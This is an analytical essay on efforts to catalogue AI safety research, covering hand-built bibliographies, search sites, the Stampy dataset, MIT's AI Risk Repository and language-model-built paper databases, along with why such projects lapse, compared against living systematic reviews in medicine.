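A project that tracks safety research at machine-learning conferences couldn't retrieve the full text of 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026 because their titles had changed between the first and final versions. It counted 2,328 safety papers at three leading conferences since 2019, but only 27 were on agent foundations and nine on AI control, so someone who searched only the proceedings would find little on either subject.

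*Researching Alignment Research*, a 2022 paper by Jan Kirchner and colleagues about collecting alignment research, has a different title in the citation they recommend. The web page for a later version of their dataset repeats that second title and gives the wrong preprint number for the paper.

### A bibliography built by hand

In December 2020, Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a list of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted to help donors assess organisations and give later projects something to build on.

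They tried to include nearly all the formal research that 17 safety organisations had produced since 2016, which came to about 360 items. About 570 more items were older works, blog posts and papers from elsewhere, which they covered less completely. They found items in earlier surveys, including Larks's reviews and the Alignment Newsletter's spreadsheet, and asked the organisations what was missing, and almost all replied.

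Riedel and Deibel included only works that were for researchers, contained something substantial about safety, and met a very low standard of quality. Their strictest rule was to leave out any paper that people would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI. Otherwise they would have had to include every paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

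In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a reader asked about several missing papers, some of them by Dan Hendrycks. One of the compilers added them but expected to drop them at the next review, because they might well have been written even if nobody worried about transformative AI. Excluding such papers makes sense for a donor who wants to know what safety money has paid for. It is much less helpful to a researcher who needs every good paper on robustness, whatever motivated it. The library keeps rejected papers under a separate tag, so readers can check Riedel and Deibel's decisions.

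The counts for technical research changed in an odd way in 2020:

| Technical safety works in the database | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers from everyone | 92 | 82 |
| With blog posts and other web content | 125 | 161 |

Depending on the row, output fell by almost a third, fell by about a tenth or rose by more than a quarter. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall in the first row. They considered the pandemic, a move to blog posts, and recent papers that nobody had reported to them yet. But late reporting should also have lowered the count for forecasting and governance, which didn't fall. Their dating method should even have raised the 2020 count, because they dated each preprint by the year of its formal publication. For example, they counted "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision-theory paper available since at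 least 2017, as a work from 2020.

Riedel and Deibel also compared the organisations' total papers and citations, dividing the credit for joint work equally. If three organisations supported a paper with 60 citations, each got a third of a paper and 20 citations. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind and OpenAI contributed the most technical papers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked less productive than it was, because by then it kept most of its research private. Riedel and Deibel warned donors that counting papers or citations has massive drawbacks. They decided not to compare the organisations year by year until they understood the drop.

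They expected to update the database every several months if there was enough interest, and thought a year of upkeep would suit a graduate student. No later public version seems to exist. A reader asked whether another update was coming and got no public reply.

### The AI Safety Papers site

The bibliography came as spreadsheets and as a library for the reference manager Zotero, neither of which is pleasant to browse. In August 2021 Ozzie Gooen released AI Safety Papers, a website he had built in a few weeks for searching the same data. It showed Rohin Shah's newsletter summaries beside the papers, and Shah suggested that readers use the site instead of his spreadsheet to search past issues.

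One early user described searching the site for their own surname and finding their manuscript at once. They liked finding Shah's summary beside another paper, since commentary on a particular paper is hard to find through Google Scholar. A search for their current research topic returned nothing interesting. They then looked for "AI and Compute", OpenAI's post on the growth of computing power in AI training. Searching for "open ai" mostly brought up other groups' work, while "OpenAI" as one word gave the right results and showed that the post was missing.

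The site handled one user's search for a known paper very well but was less useful for discovering work on a topic, partly because the underlying list had so few posts. Gooen told users that the newest data was from December 2020 and that he might not improve the site further. Someone later asked for papers from the past couple of years.

### The alignment research dataset

For *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected the full text of papers and posts instead of just their titles and dates. They worked at AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams try out research projects. They started from Riedel and Deibel's list and added material from other bibliographies, the forums and other sources.

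They then tried to find the field's subdivisions without deciding on them beforehand:

1. A model called SPECTER turned each work's title and abstract into a long list of numbers. Works on similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. A second program, UMAP, reduced these lists to positions on a map, keeping similar works close together where it could.
3. A method called k-means sorted the works into groups.
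4. The researchers skimmed each group, looked at its most prolific authors and gave it a name.

For a chosen number of groups *k*, the third step tries to minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

where *C*ⱼ is a group and *μ*ⱼ is its centre. In other words, it tries to put each work near the middle of its own group. The total can always be made smaller by adding groups, so the researchers looked for the point after which another group made little difference. They chose five:

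- Agent alignment is about systems that take actions, usually after training by trial and reward.
- Alignment foundations is about the basic concepts and theory.
- Tool alignment is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models.
- AI governance is about politics, economics and institutions.
- Value alignment is about learning what people want and stopping AI from acting against it.

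The categories are sensible, but k-means divides any collection into however many groups the user chooses, even if there are no natural boundaries between the works. On this map, forum posts and papers formed a continuum. The five groups are therefore better evidence of which works resemble each other than of how many subfields there were.

The alignment foundations group contained most of the field's seminal work but had little connection to research on agents and tools, and comparatively few people wrote most of the group's work. Kirchner and colleagues took this as support for earlier complaints that such research was insular.

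The counts show fairly clearly that there were few writers, but part of the distance on the map may come from the method. Most of the foundations work was forum posts, and the researchers acknowledged that formatting differences between posts and papers affected the numbers from SPECTER. When they later added more papers, some fell in the gap between foundations and agent alignment.

They needed the extra papers because the original collection seemed to show alignment publications on arXiv falling in recent years, and they suspected they had missed recent work. To check, they trained a simple classifier to tell alignment papers from other papers that alignment researchers cite, and used it to score everything in arXiv's main AI category. They kept papers that scored above 75 percent, a cutoff they chose after skimming some of the results. With these papers included, the collection showed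 publications rising quickly.

This makes missing papers a more likely explanation for at least part of the drop Riedel and Deibel found, though it wouldn't explain why governance research didn't drop too. It also means that anyone who used either list to judge whether the field was growing could easily have got the answer backwards.

### The version that Stampy's volunteers took over

The volunteers behind AISafety.info, also called Stampy, began working on the dataset within months. In September 2022, *AI Alignment Literature* (2022) announced that several software engineers from the project had formed a group called Alignment Ecosystem Development and would make the dataset searchable. They later favoured quality over quantity when choosing what to keep, and wrote software to fetch new articles regularly.

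A 2024 copy of the page for the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* lists 14,271 documents, including papers, forum posts, Arbital pages, video transcripts, course readings, and whole blogs and newsletters, such as Import AI. Each entry has a title, date, full text and link, and can also record karma and comment counts. Riedel and Deibel had wanted that kind of information for their project because it could help readers find notable posts that have no citations.

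Measured roughly by file size, text from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum makes up about 38 percent of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, and text from arXiv about 27 percent. Someone who searched only arXiv would miss most of this text, although some forum posts copy or summarise papers.

The missing OpenAI post, "AI and Compute", shows how the two collections differ. AI Safety Papers could return only what Riedel and Deibel had chosen to list, and they had never tried to cover blog posts fully. Stampy's software collects the whole of OpenAI's research blog, so a search of its dataset should find the post even if nobody judged it worth including. The disadvantage is that the software also collects everything else on the site.

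In a 2026 discussion, a person working on the dataset's code said that the public copy had fallen out of date, that the code needed work, and that they themselves were the main bottleneck. The software also didn't collect comments, where forum users often make their strongest objections.

### MIT's catalogue of risks

The AI Risk Repository, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has been updated more regularly, but it catalogues risks rather than research. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built it by copying every category from published frameworks that classify the dangers of AI into one database. By the 2026 version of their paper, *The AI Risk Repository*, the database had 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

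They classify each entry by who or what causes the harm (a person or an AI), whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. They also assign it to one of 24 subdomains, such as fraud, environmental harm or AI that pursues its own goals. If a chatbot accidentally reveals a customer's medical history, for instance, the cause is an AI, the harm is unintentional and comes after deployment, and the subdomain is loss of privacy. These classifications help readers compare frameworks that use the same word differently. For example, a "privacy" risk can be a model leaking its training data in one framework and government surveillance in another.

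The average framework covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. Only 3 percent of frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7 percent mention risks from several AIs interacting. These figures measure how often frameworks include a risk, not how likely or serious it is. They also depend on consistent classification. Since the second version, one person has extracted and classified the new entries, and Slattery and colleagues haven't formally tested whether outsiders would classify them the same way.

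| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Total | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | About 300 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | About 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | About 200 |

The additions reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) sum to about 1,870 rather than 1,725, so either the additions were rounded up generously or the team removed some entries. The team planned in *Repository Updates* (2024) to release an update every quarter of 2025, but it released two. Version 4 was still the latest on the initiative's list of resources in August 2026.

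### One query, two ways of finding a paper

The repository also provides a rare measurement of how much a careful academic search can miss. In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers. A record had to match all three parts of this query in its title, abstract or keywords:

- "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI"
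- "framework", "review" or a form of "taxonomy"
- "risk", "harm" or "hazard"

The query found only 21 of the 43 documents in the first version. The team found 13 more by following citations, and experts suggested the other nine.

One of the documents it missed was "AGI Safety Literature Review", a 2018 preprint by Tom Everitt and two colleagues. The title matches the first two parts of the query but has "safety" where the third part requires "risk", "harm" or "hazard", so the search could find it only through the abstract or keywords. Even if the search had found it, the team might not have screened it, because they used software to decide when to stop and left 9,343 of 17,288 records unscreened. The team added the preprint in December 2024. Riedel and Deibel had listed it four years earlier, because they worked from surveys that people in the field already knew.

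The hand-built bibliography did better on this paper, but it wouldn't have helped with anything written after 2020. The repository's rules also exclude documents that cover only one category of risk, so a paper solely about deceptive alignment wouldn't qualify.

### Letting language models do the reading

In 2026 people began using language models to build much larger collections. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers with summaries and tags. Its builder, a former quantitative trader new to the field, asked Claude to find safety papers and existing lists of them, which produced about 350 papers. The builder then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read the 3,000 or so that it confidently classified as AI safety.

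The records are short so that a model working on a particular problem can read them all and choose which papers to read in full. Stampy's chatbot instead retrieves a few passages and summarises them. Reading every record should help with questions that share few words with the relevant papers, such as which datasets somebody could reuse for a new experiment.

The three-citation rule works only for literature with formal citations, so it excludes nearly all forum posts. It could also exclude a good paper from another discipline whose author had never heard of the first 350 papers. The builder acknowledged the shortage of posts and the bias towards the starting list. Readers soon found other gaps, including two papers from Transformer Circuits and everything from Distill, an online journal known for interpretability research. The builder began adding forum posts using Stampy's code.

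*The Guardrail*, whose weekly digest ranks new papers, also has a site that sorts arXiv papers every day with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. Its builder says that the model isn't perfect but "catches most things". To put a number on that, they would need to measure recall:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{relevant papers the tool finds}}{\text{all relevant papers}}$$

It is hard to measure what share of the relevant papers a tool finds, because nobody has a complete list. A builder could test a tool against a list that people compiled separately, such as the links in a shallow review. But many of these tools started from the same earlier lists, so they will tend to miss the same papers, and agreement between them would make them look more complete than they are.

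Neither builder reports an error rate for missing papers or for false statements about the included ones. A tool that searches stored records is less likely to invent a paper than an assistant that writes references from memory, but its records can still be false, as the shallow review's invented titles showed.

MIT's team now publishes instructions for AI assistants that use its data, including one to check the linked pages before giving exact figures. But in June 2026 the home page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative still gave the number of frameworks as 65, six months after the repository had reached 74, so an assistant that followed the instructions could still give the wrong number.

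### Evidence of use

| Resource | Began | Contents | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riedel and Deibel's bibliography | December 2020 | About 930 works | Public data from 2020 |
| AI Safety Papers | August 2021 | The same works | No known update to the data |
| Alignment research dataset | June 2022 | 14,271 documents in 2024 | Public copy out of date, code still in use |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | August 2024 | 1,725 risks | Version 4, December 2025 |
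| The Guardrail | January 2026 | New arXiv papers | Active in May 2026 |
| Claude's paper database | 2026 | Nearly 4,000 papers | Builder adding forum posts in 2026 |

Riedel and Deibel asked people to tell them if the database had informed a donation or led them to a new paper. Commenters on LessWrong thanked them and praised the charts, but none reported either. The database was much more useful to people building other tools, and few other attempts to organise alignment research have had so many successors. Gooen put it on a website, and Kirchner's group used it as the starting point for a dataset that Stampy's volunteers took over. That dataset supplies the AISafety.info chatbot, and its code is now helping to extend the database that Claude compiled.

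There is less evidence that these tools helped anyone do research. Gooen used AI Safety Papers to get a sense of how promising a researcher or institution was, mainly by reading the newsletter summaries. The builder of the Claude database used it to find datasets for testing a Chinese language model. Both had built the tools they used and already understood them.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative says that governments, companies and academics use its work, and its home page has several testimonials, but the best-documented uses are by the initiative itself. For the initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed the repository's 24 subdomains. On average, they gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no further precautions. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels,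 Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a tool that connects the repository to the initiative's data on incidents and laws. These datasets share the repository's categories, so if the team changed the categories substantially, it would have to reclassify entries in several datasets.

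## Why some projects stopped and others continued

Four of the nine cases have ended, and the other five continue at least in part.

| Case | Years active | Who did the work | Known hours or money | Stated reason for stopping | What remains in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong annual review | 2019– | Paid team, with 94 reviewers and 363 voters in the latest round | About eight weeks a year | Still running | Rankings, Best of LessWrong page |
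| Alignment Newsletter | 2018–2022 | Rohin Shah, with helpers | About 15 hours an issue in 2019 | None for the end, but busy and tired before it | Summaries, which later search tools copied |
| Later newsletters | 2016– | Individuals and nonprofits | Mostly unknown | Rarely any | Several still publish |
| Surveys by one or two authors | 2016–2022 | Larks, Larsen and Lifland, and others | About 75 hours for the 2022 map | Larks: time, conflicts of interest, less use to small donors | Old editions, as reading lists |
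| Shallow reviews | 2023– | Gavin, then a small team | One to two hours an entry, with grants since 2024 | Not known to have stopped | 2025 edition, website and data |
| Arbital | 2015–2017 | Up to three staff, Yudkowsky, about a dozen writers | $300,000 and over four years of programming | Burnout, too few writers | Pages on LessWrong |
| Later wikis and answer sites | By 2022– | Volunteers, paid fellows, language models | About $100,000 for AISafety.info's 2023 fellowships | AISafety.info: short of money. Longterm Wiki: none | LessWrong's tag pages, AISafety.info's answers |
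| MTAIR | 2019–2023 | Seven laboratory staff and nine volunteers | One year of laboratory funding, then grants | None | The map and one working model |
| Databases and search tools | 2020– | Pairs of researchers, volunteers, a team at MIT | A few weeks for one site | Mostly none | Data and code inside later tools |

Nobody has said publicly why several of these projects ended, so any explanation has to be inferred from what people said earlier or did next. Six explanations each fit at least one case: the work depended on one person, contributors earned little credit, the design required too much of them, the literature grew too large for the method, the funding ended, or the maintainer's job or views changed. For each explanation, there is also a case that counts against it.

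### One person or several

Relying on one person makes a project fragile, but it doesn't explain why that person stops. Shah chose the newsletter's papers and wrote most of the summaries, so nobody else could simply have put out the next issue, but he never blamed its end on this dependence. Jack Clark has kept Import AI going for ten years, while MTAIR ended despite having 16 people.

Sharing responsibility for a project can also slow it down. In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev recalls that after Yudkowsky stopped directing the product, the three staff members shared responsibility for it and discussed every decision in minute detail. He concluded that each area needs one person who is ultimately responsible. He also disliked being a sole founder, because the work stopped when he was stuck, whereas a partner would usually have made some progress.

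The two lessons are compatible, because a project can have one person in charge and others who know the work well enough to take over. LessWrong's annual review is close to this, since Raymond Arnold has run many of the rounds and several colleagues have organised parts of them.

### Credit and effort

The best evidence about credit comes from Qiaochu Yuan, who said that writing for Arbital seemed to bring little of the thanks he got from answering questions elsewhere. Andreev also suspected that people are especially unwilling to do extra work when their name isn't on it. But Shah, who wrote in 2019 that the newsletter was what he was best known for, and Larks, whose reviews earned plenty of karma, both stopped anyway. Lack of credit may better explain why people don't join a project than why they leave one.

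Arbital is also the main example of a design that required too much work. Andreev himself said its modular pages were very hard to write. The same explanation is plausible for MTAIR, which needed experts to supply a great many probabilities, but this is an inference.

The Alignment Newsletter is evidence that people will do unglamorous work. Most of the people Shah recruited to summarise papers did a fair amount of it, and the scheme ended because he chose not to replace them. Arbital asked less of its readers, who could rate a claim in seconds, but Andreev still found almost nobody willing to put work into improving debate.

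One difference is that Shah had hundreds of subscribers before he advertised for writers, whereas Arbital had to find readers and writers at the same time. Andreev says this was difficult because writers wanted readers, and readers wanted good pages. He later thought he should have recruited bloggers who would bring their own audiences, or tried to move the Agent Foundations Forum, an existing discussion site for alignment researchers, onto Arbital.

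### More papers, less money

Larks said his reviews took a lot of time, which suggests that the field outgrew his method, although he didn't say so. The shallow reviews covered even more papers, with less text on each one. The annual review handles thousands of posts because voters discard most of them before anyone has to write a review. Growth in the literature forces people to change their method or stop, but it doesn't determine which they do.

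Lack of money is a stated reason only for AISafety.info's cutbacks. After its laboratory funding ended, MTAIR's team found other grants and produced more work, so lack of money is a weak explanation for the project's end.

Arbital is the clearest case against the idea that projects stopped for lack of money, because it had raised $300,000 only months before Andreev burned out. A commenter with start-up experience objected that money can solve even burnout, since a company can hire people. New staff might have taken over the programming, but they wouldn't have helped much with a design that existed mostly in Yudkowsky's head, and Arbital had no income to keep paying them.

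Ozzie Gooen's organisation, QURI, falls somewhere in between. In the comments on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he wrote that raising money had never been trivial, even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million. Two large funders had taken an interest in this kind of work, but both their programmes closed fairly quickly. Computing costs frustrated him, but QURI hadn't run out of money when he left.

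### New jobs and changed views

Gooen left QURI for a new job, and Zoe Williams stopped writing *EA & LW Forum Weekly Summaries* for a similar reason. The weekly series summarised popular posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, with support from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. After the first week of May 2023, Williams announced a hiatus because of a new role as a research manager at the same organisation. No issue has appeared since.

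A new job doesn't always end a project. Clark kept writing Import AI after co-founding Anthropic, and Shah continued the newsletter after he joined DeepMind. Whether the work still benefits the person doing it seems to matter more. Shah was learning less from the reading, and Larks no longer needed the reviews to stay involved in the community. Clark's reading presumably still helps with his job.

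This explanation fits more cases than any other, including the annual review, which is part of somebody's paid work each winter. But it rests on a few passing remarks, and it is hard to refute because almost anyone who gives up a project can name a benefit that had faded.

### Living reviews in medicine

Medicine has far more cases of reviews that stopped or continued. A systematic review searches for all the studies on a question and combines their results by rules set in advance. Since 2014, some teams have called their reviews "living", promising to keep searching and to add important new evidence as it appears, but many of them didn't do so.

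*Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 living reviews from Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews in health. By June 2023, 13 had no updates, eight had one, and four had more than one. Among those with updates, the median gap between versions was 410 days. Six teams had promised an update every four to six months, but only one kept to its schedule.

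Other samples had similar results. *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* (Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) counted living reviews on COVID-19 from all publishers. *Comparison of Updates to Living Systematic Reviews* (Tiguman, Silva and Galvão) also included other subjects. For comparison, *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed Cochrane reviews from 2010, and *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* covers two decades of them.

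| Sample | Reviews | Share with at least one update |
|---|---|---|
| Living, COVID-19, Cochrane (De Silva and colleagues) | 25 | 48% |
| Living, COVID-19, all publishers (Heron and colleagues) | 97 | 35% |
| Living, any subject, published by 2020 (Tiguman and colleagues) | 52 | 60% |
| Cochrane reviews from 2010, followed to 2017 | 682 | 43% |
| Cochrane reviews of treatments and other interventions, 2003–2024 | 8,141 | 37% |

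Living reviews compare better with other reviews only after allowing for their age. Many were only a year or two old when counted, while the oldest Cochrane reviews had had about twenty years in which to be updated. Living reviews in Tiguman's sample took an average of 14 months to get a first update, while the median for Cochrane's intervention reviews was nearly five years. Promising to keep a review current probably speeds up updates, unless teams make that promise about subjects they would have updated quickly anyway.

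Tiguman and colleagues also tested what predicted an update. At any given time, a COVID-19 review that had not yet been updated was about 3.6 times as likely to get its first update as one on another subject, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 9.6. Each extra point of the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite it, raised the rate by about 10 percent, so a ten-point gap would mean a rate about 2.6 times as high. Free access made no detectable difference, but 50 of the 52 reviews were free to read, so any difference would have been hard to detect.

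Urgency and prestige therefore seem to help, but Tiguman and colleagues didn't test funding or team size, and the evidence on those is mostly self-reported. De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors, who mentioned lost funding, the work of screening search results, and colleagues returning to their normal jobs as the pandemic eased. Some also felt that policymakers treated a living review as just another study. In the survey *Updating Systematic Reviews*, 71 of 101 organisations that produce or fund such reviews had known that a review was out of date but lacked the money, staff or time to begin an update.

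The Cochrane authors also blamed slow editors, and the records support them on this point. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later were published that quickly. Forum projects don't have this delay, since anyone can post an update immediately, but many lapsed anyway.

Heron's team ran a living review of COVID-19 infections without symptoms, a subject whose literature grew much more abruptly than alignment's. Their first search, in March 2020, found 89 records to check, and a search in February 2021 found 4,213. The seven core members were overwhelmed, so they automated the searches and recruited 20 volunteers, who each promised at least three hours a month. The review continued, much as the shallow reviews did after their method changed.

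An earlier set of pilot living systematic reviews often took little work to maintain. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* reports that two to four authors maintained each review, and that five of the reviews had some money for staff. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors in the pilots spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month. The Alignment Newsletter took Shah 15 hours an issue, or about 65 hours a month when it was weekly. That is about twice the top of the pilots' range, although he would have done some of the reading anyway.

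Reviews can be updated continually. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane team reviewing e-cigarettes as a way to quit smoking, which searched for studies every month for two years and published three full updates. The Pan American Health Organization's review of COVID-19 treatments had 48 updates and grew from 44 studies to 924 trials.

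### When stopping is right

A review that stops being updated hasn't necessarily failed. Of 204 updated Cochrane reviews with a combined analysis of their main outcome, only eight reached a different conclusion, and 111 had no new trials to add to that analysis. Many teams behind living reviews perhaps shouldn't have promised to keep updating them. In *Compliance with existing standards*, Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues applied Cochrane's three criteria for needing a living review, one of which is that the topic is a priority for decisions. Ten of 23 Cochrane reviews clearly met all three, and none of 23 from other publishers did.

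Heron and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop. They planned to end their own review once its estimates were stable or the question no longer mattered. The medical journal BMJ runs a living review for two years and then considers whether to continue it.

One reason Larks gave for stopping was that small donors had less use for his advice. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel's bibliography served its purpose as a starting point for other tools, even though they didn't keep it up to date. Shah may well do more good at DeepMind than he would by summarising papers. If so, it was sensible for him to end the newsletter, and the only real loss was that nobody replaced it.

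The argument is weaker for maps of a whole field than for medical questions, because a list of who is working on what keeps changing, while an estimate of whether a drug works can stabilise. Readers also can't tell a finished review from a neglected one. De Silva and colleagues found 119 further trials that might have belonged in 16 of the Cochrane reviews, about as many as those reviews already covered. The review authors mostly believed their conclusions still held, but they had no easy way to tell anyone. One said, "there is no way to show that, and nobody knows what we are thinking".

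People therefore need to announce when they stop. Heron and colleagues found no team that had clearly done so. In 2016, Cochrane proposed labelling each review "up to date", "update pending" or "no update planned", but never used the labels. They would suit a forum wiki just as well. The Alignment Forum's *Newsletters* page, which Multicore and Shah last edited in 2020, still described the Alignment Newsletter as weekly years after its last issue.

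Larks announced that he was stopping, but Shah had written in the Alignment Newsletter that he intended to resume it, so anyone thinking of starting a replacement that summer had a reason to wait. There is no evidence that anybody waited, but a two-line notice would have made clear whether the newsletter would continue.

### Writing or checking

Language models can reduce the reading. Natarajan and colleagues describe a screening tool that left people with an average of 36 percent of the records to check by hand, saving an estimated seven weeks on a review of 10,000 records. If a tool did as well on alignment papers, someone who spent Shah's five minutes on each paper left to check could cover 731 papers in about 22 hours instead of 61. That estimate may be optimistic, because a medical team can specify in advance which trials qualify, while a good digest depends on what its editor finds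 new or important.

Extracting facts is harder to delegate. In one test, two models, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, gave the same answer for 87 percent of items, and 94 percent of those shared answers were right. When they disagreed, each criticised the other's answer, after which 76 percent were right. For 1,000 items, the expected numbers of mistakes are

$$\text{agreed: }870\times0.06\approx52,\qquad\text{disagreed: }130\times0.24\approx31$$

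A person who checked only the 130 disagreements could correct 31 mistakes but would miss the other 52, which are among the 870 answers that looked safe. These models are more than two years old, and newer ones presumably make fewer mistakes, but finding the few that remain still requires checking every answer.

The alignment projects had the same trouble. Human reviewers missed the invented titles in the 2025 shallow review, and the Longterm Wiki left much of the checking to its readers. Models have removed a good part of the work of searching and sorting, and have replaced much of the work of writing with checking. They may still make a project viable if someone is willing to check their output, since correcting a draft is often quicker than writing one.

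Automated tools also need someone to maintain them. Of the 34 AI and semi-automated tools that Natarajan and colleagues found in studies of living reviews, only one helped with publishing updates. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* is a living review of software for automating reviews. Schmidt and colleagues, who maintain it, stopped using their own program for daily updates because its code had aged and become unreliable, and its automatic search of PubMed, a medical database, returned different results from a manual search. They now screen new papers once a year.
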